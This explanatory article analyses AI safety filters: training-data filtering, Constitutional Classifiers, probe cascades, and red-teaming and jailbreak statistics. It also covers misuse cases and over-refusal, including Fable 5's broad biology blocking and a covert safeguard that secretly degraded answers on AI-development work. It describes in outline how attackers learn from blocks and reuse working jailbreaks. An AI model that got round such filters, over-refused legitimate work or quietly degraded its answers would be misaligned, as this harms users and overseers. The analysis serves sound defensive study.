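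With no safety measures, the models trained on more 4chan were more toxic. On one standard set of prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 41 out of 100 with no 4chan to 50 with 10% 4chan. The researchers then steered the models by finding the direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the opposite way as the model wrote. Weak steering reduced the clean model's score to 36 and the 10% model's to 16. Strong steering reduced the clean model's score to 20, which was still higher than the 10% model's score under weak steering, and the clean model lost more of its general ability.

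Li and colleagues propose that this happens because a model has to fit many concepts into limited space. If it rarely sees toxic text in training, the internal activity that represents toxicity also serves other purposes, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those too. More examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data. The benefit of adding 4chan data peaked at 10%, after which the steered models became more toxic again.

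The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. An automated attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and on 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. That second gap is 15 prompts, which could be chance. Strong steering also reduced the general ability of the model trained on toxic text more than that of the clean model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training on toxic text.

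O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, but much easier to jailbreak by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. This strengthens the case that filtering out harmful text in general can backfire, at least in small models.

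### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters removed different things. *Deep Ignorance* removed knowledge, such as facts about particular viruses. A model can learn a precise fact only from documents that contain or imply it, so deleting those documents works. The other two studies removed examples of a tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model that can write fluent English and follow instructions already has nearly everything it needs to write an insult, even if it has read few. Deleting the examples mostly removes its chance to learn what to avoid.

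Many requests test both a model's willingness to comply and its knowledge. If someone asks a chatbot trained on filtered data for dangerous technical help, it may agree at once but give useless instructions. A test of compliance would count this as a failure of the filter, while a test of knowledge would count it as a success. The studies may therefore disagree partly because they measured different things.

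Rathi and Radford found evidence against this explanation. After refusal training, their model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one. If a model had to know a subject before it could learn to refuse questions about it, filtering out medical content should have made refusal training less effective.

This is good evidence against the claim that models always need bad data to refuse well. It fits the distinction between knowledge and propensity, because medicine is a body of knowledge. But only one of the three filters tested produced the improvement. Masking medical words led to slightly fewer refusals than using no filter, and document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, made the model refuse many ordinary requests.

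The task was also easier than refusing harmful requests in general. The model could probably succeed just by noticing unfamiliar medical words, but a request for help with stalking someone contains no such words. Even for technical subjects, a model that recognises only the topic would refuse everyone who asks about it, including vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford didn't test whether jailbreaks could overcome the refusals.

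The distinction is probably broadly right, since it explains results that otherwise seem to conflict. But O'Brien and colleagues proposed it after seeing those results, and the studies also differ in model size, training data and attacks. A better test would train one set of models, filtering technical knowledge from the data for some and abusive text from the data for others, and attack them all in the same ways.

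### What each error does to robustness

When a knowledge filter misses a harmful document, the model learns part of the subject, so a later attacker can extract that knowledge with a prompt and needs less fine-tuning to restore the rest. Comparing token filtering with document filtering gives a rough idea of the effect, because token filtering also catches medical passages in documents that aren't mainly about medicine. Compared with document filtering, it doubled the fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and increased it about ninefold in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Glarou and Jaggi rejected the threshold that best balanced precision and recall because it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. They cited Shilov and colleagues' finding that even a few misses can teach a model a lot.

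A knowledge filter's false positives seem to have little effect on robustness. O'Brien and colleagues' models knew about as much of the target subject whether or not ModernBERT restored harmless documents to the training data. Deleting a lot of general biology might slow an attacker, who would have to teach the model the background as well as the dangerous part, but none of these experiments separates that effect from the effect of removing the dangerous material itself. Even if the effect exists, it would be a poor reason to delete harmless text, because legitimate users would lose the same background.

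False positives may do the most damage when a filter targets toxic or generally harmful text. Maini and colleagues kept only documents that scored 0, so they must have discarded many that described or condemned harm without promoting it, like the "topical" pages that Mendu and colleagues counted separately. A model could learn from such pages what harmful behaviour looks like and why people object to it. Adding rewritten text of that kind reduced compliance from 43.8% to 33.6%. The rewritten versions also spelled out the risks, so the original pages might not have helped as much. But the result suggests that a developer who filters for abuse should be careful to keep news reports, history and criticism.

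The toxic text that a filter misses has a more mixed effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on some toxic text made a model easier to steer away from toxic output, but more toxic without steering. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch it off, leaving a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

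## When the live filter misses a harmful exchange

When the live filter misses a harmful exchange, one person gets one answer and the model stays the same, whereas a harmful document that gets past the training-data filter changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. If the live filter's misses were spread randomly among ordinary users, most would probably do little damage, because few people who came across a dangerous answer would want to act on it.

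The live filter's misses aren't random, because users can look for them. Most people who write web pages have never heard of the training-data filter that will score their pages, but someone trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot chooses the request, finds out at once whether the live filter blocked it, and can try again. If an attempt works, that person can use the same approach for the next question and tell other people about it.

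### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a filter misses a share m of harmful requests, and that somebody makes k attempts, each with the same independent chance of getting through. The filter stops all of them with probability (1 − m)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k

A filter with 99% recall misses 1% of harmful exchanges, so m is 1%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting m to 0.1% lowers this chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

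Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps sending nearly the same request, because a classifier that blocked the first version will probably block the second. Some requests are also more likely to get through than others. If the 1% that got through were all about one topic the classifier didn't recognise, someone asking about any other topic could fail a hundred times in a row.

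The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal. Once an approach works, the next attempt has a much better chance than 1%, and so do the attempts of anyone who copies it. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract reasoning that Claude normally keeps hidden. Most failed, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that had worked. The lab wanted training data, but someone seeking dangerous information could use the same method.

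A filter's recall on a fixed set of test requests is a poor predictor of whether a determined attacker will get through. A better test is to pay people to attack the filter and to measure how long they take to succeed.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues did this for the live filter they described in early 2025. They trained its two classifiers as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English describing harmful and harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories included acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones included explaining school chemistry.
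2. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers in each category.
3. Software produced variations of these examples in other languages and styles, including the styles of known jailbreaks.
4. The team fine-tuned both classifiers on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. The one that reads answers learned to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete one would be harmful.

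Sharma and colleagues report that including the harmless categories improved the filter's resistance to attack by more than 40%. Those examples contain no attacks, but they can help because the team chose its thresholds by limiting the share of harmless requests that the filter could block. A classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can stay within that limit at a lower threshold, where it catches more attacks.

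Researchers tested a prototype filter by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can find the weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly every question. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as that model would give, the most successful participant got six answers across all attempts. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest, so a single value of m would describe this filter badly.

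The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Any classifier will miss fewer harmful exchanges if it can block nearly half of all conversations, but no company could sell such a system.

The team then built a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without the classifiers refused 14%. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic, not this one.

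In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. The rules helped the attackers because they could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

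Lowering the threshold would have caught more of these attempts, but it would also have blocked many more legitimate questions from chemists. The practical version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. This difference has little effect on the average over all traffic because few users ask about advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the trade-off comes from classifiers being too weak at chemistry.

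### How much a partial failure helps an attacker

Even the best participant against the prototype got full answers to only six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this to estimate how much the filter would hinder somebody whose project has many steps. They assumed that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the filter lets through a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, the chance of completing a step is

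0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps of a project is about 8% (0.95^50) without the filter and about 0.0002% (0.77^50) with it. The filter makes success about 36,000 times less likely, which the paper rounds to five orders of magnitude.

This result depends heavily on assuming that one failed step ends the project. If the person instead notices each failure and gets one more try at that step, with the same odds, the chance of completing a step rises to about 94.7% with the filter and 99.75% without it. Over 50 steps, the filter then makes success only about 13 times less likely. Sharma and colleagues concede that people could recover from some errors by asking again, and they present the model as an illustration. The model gives some reason to think that a filter can be useful even if it sometimes misses, but the benefit could be almost any size.

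Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A novice using such a jailbreak would often get a wrong answer and might not know it. But the drops differed enough that the researchers expected attackers to find jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less.

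### A cheap classifier followed by a better one

In further tests of the 2025 design, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited the way it judged requests and answers separately. They replaced the request classifier with the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads an answer together with the request, and found that it worked well enough on its own. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run, so they placed it second in a cascade, after a cheaper classifier that checks everything.

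Under the cost rule, the first stage can have a very low threshold because a false positive there uses only a little computing, which makes C_FP tiny. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the second stage to a manager who takes over a doubtful case.

The first stage also needs a low threshold because the second checks only the exchanges that the first flags. If the first stage flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. If the first stage flagged only 80%, the cascade would catch 76%.

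The first stage of the finished system is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's internal activity. It multiplies the numbers that the model computes while processing text by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

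The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. If it had decided alone at the same threshold, it would have refused 110 times as many exchanges as the whole system did. The final score is an average of the probe's score and the second classifier's, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The average worked better than either score alone because the two classifiers tended to make different mistakes.

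The team had people attack each version and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, with the oldest as 100 | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
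| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The finished system clearly saves a lot of computing, and would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gains in robustness are less certain, because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the finished system had been as weak as the oldest one, the team would have expected to find three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the two cascades could easily be chance. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

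Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop seems to have come from improvements other than the change in design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The finished system refused slightly more often than the two versions before it.

Participants in the paid programme spent about 1,700 hours on the finished system and found no universal jailbreak. They also found none that gave full detail for the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. Failure to find one in a contest with modest prizes is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do.

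### Finding and fixing a miss

Repeated attempts also help the developer detect attackers, because a person who gets through on one attempt in 100 has about 99 requests blocked. Suppose the developer reviews every account after its third block and bans those it judges malicious. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have only about a 3% chance of getting something through before the third block, compared with 63% over 100 attempts.

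The rule would also catch some honest users. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests, a user who sent 1,000 of them would have about a 1.4% chance of at least three blocks. If it blocked 26% of a chemist's questions, the chemist would reach three blocks after about a dozen questions. A person therefore has to review an account before banning it. Attackers can also get around a ban by opening new accounts.

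The developer can also retrain the classifier. With Sharma and colleagues' method, the developer adds the new kind of attack to the constitution and generates fresh examples, which should take far less time than pretraining a new model. Testing and negotiation can take longer than the training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then reported that they had gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The US government issued an export control directive on June 12. In its post on redeploying the model, Anthropic describes two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others.

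A company with records of past conversations can also check whether anyone else used the same weakness. After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that the model hadn't produced some of the examples and that the others contained only public information. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Outsiders can't verify this, since only the company can read the records. No comparable check is possible when a training-data filter misses a document, because nobody can list the answers that the document influenced.

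Some misses have nothing to do with the classifier's accuracy. In the first red-teaming programme, a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much larger gap in filtering, which lasted 11 months. The filter's recall on those exchanges was zero, however well it did in tests. Retraining the classifier doesn't fix such gaps, so a developer also has to check regularly that every route to the model passes through the filter.

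### Research that could be legitimate

All of these remedies depend on the developer being able to recognise a miss afterwards. In the biology section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which it often couldn't. They involved working scientists whose research could lead to treatments or to weapons, and who had got around the company's restrictions on where people can use Claude.

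In the first case, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. It might have helped with vaccines, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned all the linked accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude also ended up helping to edit papers from the chikungunya project.

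In the second case, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept a bird flu researcher on its weakest models for several weeks. The company judged that the weakest models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers had made each exchange less useful, though they hadn't stopped the exchanges.

The classifier didn't block the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history was of little use in judging any one of them. The remaining two involved redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifier let nearly all of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts studying new molecules.

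Whether the toxin projects count as misses depends on the definition of harm. The classifier correctly let them through under the definition it was trained to apply. They might be serious failures under a definition that covered any help to a possible weapons programme, but Anthropic doesn't know what the researchers intended. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the company, which doesn't assert in its report that any of the scientists meant harm. Nobody can calculate the filter's recall on work like this without knowing which projects were harmful.

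A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem if its only input were the text. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain technical question wants a weapon, and that all 1,000 word it the same way. The most accurate possible score is then 0.001 for each of them. Under the cost rule, the filter should block the question only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false positive, and blocking it would also block the 999 honest researchers.

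Knowing who is asking can change the probability that a request is harmful. A verified job at a vaccine laboratory lowers it, and a false identity raises it, though plenty of people have innocent reasons to hide where they are. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. In the two toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, which it could do without deciding what the research was for.

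A wider search by Anthropic suggests how common this ambiguity is. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

### When the developer can't correct a miss

Banning an account doesn't undo work the user has already taken away. One Claude user built a phone surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban stopped further development but didn't affect the finished product.

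An attacker can also move to a model with a weaker filter. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model. If the weaker models can give the same help, improving the strongest filters does little to protect the public.

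If a developer releases a model's weights, or someone steals them, the developer can't search usage records, ban accounts or send out a better classifier for those copies. The remaining protection comes from how the model was trained, including whether a training-data filter kept harmful knowledge out of it.

Another lab can get part of the same result without stealing anything, by training its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects. A live filter would let most of these exchanges through, and it doesn't cover the new model's outputs.

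Even when the developer keeps full control, a quick correction can stop a harm already under way only if that harm takes more than one answer. If somebody needs help with 50 steps and the developer fixes the filter after the fifth, the filter can still block help with the other 45. But a single answer can contain working code for breaking into a hospital's computers or encourage someone to act on suicidal thoughts, and retraining the classifier the next day protects only people affected by later exchanges.

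## When the live filter blocks harmless requests

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew that the live filter would flag a great many harmless requests. When the filter flagged a request about biology, chemistry or hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is called a fallback. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

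Filters on earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened them because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, a version of the model without these safeguards predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

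The company could instead have held the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Launching early gave programmers a better model sooner and took nothing from biologists, who could still use Opus 4.8. This is a good argument for a crude filter on launch day, but it gets weaker with every month the filter stays in place, because the company could have used that time to build a better one.

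Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Under the cost rule, this is a low threshold, but the rule doesn't account for the protection the margin gives against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes a dangerous request look slightly safer than it is, the request may still fall inside the margin and get blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

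After the US government's export controls of June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. The model came back on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In its own tests, Anthropic had found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Programmers therefore got more false alarms because Anthropic was blocking something that other models would do anyway. For Anthropic, the main risk of another such miss was probably having to withdraw the model again.

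### What a rate per session hides

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even when the average across sessions is low, the filter can make the model useless to some people.

Suppose that 2% of sessions are about biology and the filter flags all of them, while it flags 1% of the rest. It then flags about 3% of sessions overall. A typical user would see a fallback in one session out of 100, but a biologist would see one in every session.

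Long tasks cause a similar problem. Many people now use Claude as an agent, which works through a task by itself and may make hundreds of requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of three requests has a 0.3% chance of at least one, and a session of 500 requests has a 39% chance. If 5% of sessions have 500 requests and the rest have three, the filter interrupts only 2.3% of sessions overall. But it interrupts 39% of the long sessions, which contain 90% of all requests.

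A single flag also affects later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. Switching back may cause another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a flag. An agent that reads a lot of web pages has many more chances to encounter such text.

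Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told software developers that when the filter blocked a request, programs calling the model directly would get a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback on every request. If a developer forgot to update a retry button, the retry would fail. When several agents worked on one task, only the agent that triggered the filter moved to the weaker model, so different parts of the work could come from different models.

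The 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' finished system flagged. Their figure counts exchanges, and a session can contain hundreds of them. Their system also covered a much narrower set of subjects.

### What outside testers found

Independent testers could see how unevenly the false alarms were distributed because they ran the same questions on many models and knew each question's subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results.

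Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. One method accepted answers from Opus 4.8 when the filter intervened, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. On the company's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the first method and 74.92% with the second. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th. Anthropic's 2025 filter had also flagged many of that test's chemistry questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

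These were exam questions with known answers, so almost none of the refusals can have prevented any harm. The first score also shows that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could answer most of the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked, so a student who only wanted the right answer would have lost little.

The fallback helped less on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, the filter intervened on about 35% of tasks, often switching models partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. This gap doesn't seem to arise because the interrupted tasks were harder. They were no harder than the rest at least for GPT-5.5, a competing model from OpenAI, which scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 24.0% overall.

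Another company, Artificial Analysis, found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still came first, 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8. The ranking is for a mixture of two models, and the mixture changes whenever Anthropic adjusts the filter.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice. According to the model's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities and safety tests, the company would deliberately weaken Fable 5's answers when it detected work on building leading AI models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

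Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access for research without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve building AI. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. His complaint is about the rule's purpose, so it would apply equally to an open refusal. The others objected at least partly to the secrecy.

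Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The company's explanation, which Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced from its developer account, was about false positives:

> "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust"

It added that invisible safeguards could be narrower, letting the company ship quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

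The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker can learn from each visible block, so the developer needs a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests. If users can't tell that the filter acted, attackers can't learn from it, and the developer can set a higher threshold that blocks fewer harmless requests.

But the secrecy works only if the user can't tell that an answer is bad. Someone building a large AI model can often test training code by running it and compare it with another model's code. People who rely on the answer because they can't check it are the least likely to notice. A false positive harms them more than a refusal would, since they may act on bad advice instead of looking elsewhere.

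People outside the company also couldn't have checked that there were few false positives. A wrongly flagged user would have had no reason to complain about the filter, just as users of a model trained on filtered data can't tell why it is bad at virology. This removes one of a live filter's main advantages, that its mistakes come to light quickly. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a wider problem. If a company can quietly weaken a model's answers after training, users can no longer rely on the published description of how it trained the model to behave. Forethought wants companies to give guarantees about the running system as well.

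Making this safeguard visible doesn't seem to have caused a large, lasting increase in false positives. On its help page, Anthropic lists AI development among the subjects with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, and describes the blocked tasks as a narrow set. The page gives no numbers, so the rate may still be higher than it would be if the safeguard were hidden.

### The August revision

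On August 7, Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter. It had used comments from experts inside and outside the company to rewrite the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The update mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means or how cells divide. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because they are dual-use. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then, the fallback model for biology was the newer Opus 5.

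It isn't entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August announcement refers to all biology fallbacks. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, the same percentage applies only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The difference could be large. If the old filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional ones, an 85% fall in the total would leave 150. An 85% fall in the elementary ones alone would leave 320.

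The false-positive rate also depends on the definition of a false positive. Anthropic counts one only when the filter flags something outside the subjects it is meant to cover. The filter is meant to cover dual-use biology, so Anthropic counts blocking an honest virologist's question as a correct decision. Biology can therefore appear on the company's list of subjects with low false-positive rates even though the filter blocks much of what virologists ask. If every blocked harmless request counted as a false positive, the rate for virologists would be very high.

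Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Without that figure, the 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how much the classifier improved. A company could get the same drop by ignoring 85% of its flags at random, and the filter would then miss most of the harmful requests it used to catch. Much of the improvement is probably real, because Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier with better examples of what to allow, but the announcement doesn't rule out some loss of recall.

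In June, by contrast, the company had given a figure for the attack its new cybersecurity classifier blocked but none for the extra false alarms.

The cybersecurity filter improved too. According to Anthropic, people using its coding tool with Fable 5.1 could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that didn't make the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The company now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code that exploits them. For this filter, the company did report on missed harmful requests, in general terms. Neither its own tests nor those of outside organisations had found a jailbreak of critical severity.

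The benchmark *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors. It has 500 prompts that try to get dangerous help with subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. Each model gets a risk score, which is higher when it gives more dangerous help, and an over-refusal score, which is higher when it refuses more of the harmless prompts.

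| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Over-refusal score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

DeepSeek-R1 has the best score in the right-hand column, but it also gave the most dangerous help. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the scores are of historical interest. They reflect the models' own refusals as well as any separate filter. Still, o1 refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was only modestly riskier, so the developers weren't all facing the same fixed trade-off.

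### Refusing, falling back or checking who is asking

How much a false positive costs depends on what the filter does after it flags a request.

| Response to a flagged request | What an honest user gets | What an attacker learns | How the developer finds mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing, and knows it | Which requests the filter flags | Complaints and tests |
| Visible fallback | A weaker answer, labelled as such | Which requests the filter flags | Complaints and tests, though a satisfied user may not complain |
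| Silent degradation | A bad answer that may look like a good one | Little, unless the attacker can test the answer | Only its own tests |
| Verified access | The full answer, after an application | How to apply, or whose account to steal | Contact with known users |

A fallback costs an honest user less than a refusal, so it seems to justify a lower threshold. But it also gives a malicious user something, and the cost rule has to count both. Let V be the value that an honest user loses when the weaker model answers, and H the expected harm avoided when a malicious user gets the weaker model. The threshold is then

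V / (V + H)

Suppose a full answer is worth 10 to an honest user and does 1,000 of expected harm in the wrong hands. If the filter refuses a request, an honest user loses 10, while refusing a malicious user prevents 1,000 of harm. The filter should therefore flag requests whose probability of misuse is above 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. Now suppose flagged requests go to a weaker model instead, whose answer is worth 8 to an honest user and would do only 100 of expected harm in the wrong hands. Flagging an honest user's request now loses 2, and flagging a malicious one prevents 900, so the threshold falls to about 0.2% and the developer should flag many more requests.

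If the weaker model would still cause 800 units of harm, the filter prevents only 200, and the threshold is 2 / 202, or about 1% again. A fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold only when the weaker model is nearly as good for honest users and much less useful to attackers. This may well be true when honest users ask about blood tests and attackers ask for a plan for a weapon. It seems less likely in advanced biology, where both want the same help.

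Figures for later models suggest how small the gap can be. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the vetted-user version of Anthropic's strongest model scored 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Opus 5.5, from the weaker model family, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the gap is that small on other dual-use tasks, most of the protection from a fallback must come from the weaker model's own filter. Opus models have such filters, which sometimes block the request a second time, but Opus 5 still drafted the grant application on viruses related to smallpox that Anthropic described in its September report.

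Blocked requests can also cost users money. At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, users paid nothing for a request blocked before the model began to answer. Anthropic later began to charge for these requests when they involve biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model, and it charges separately for the weaker model's answer. The company says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A charge per attempt should discourage someone who plans to make thousands, but virologists whose harmless requests are blocked also have to pay it.

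Verified access avoids the problem of V and H rising together, because the developer can give the full answer to one person and withhold it from another who asks in the same words. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers its strongest model with safeguards designed for professional research. The model's other safeguards all stay in place. A parallel programme for cybersecurity lets approved users get help with techniques that defenders also use, but not with tasks like writing ransomware, which have almost no legitimate purpose.

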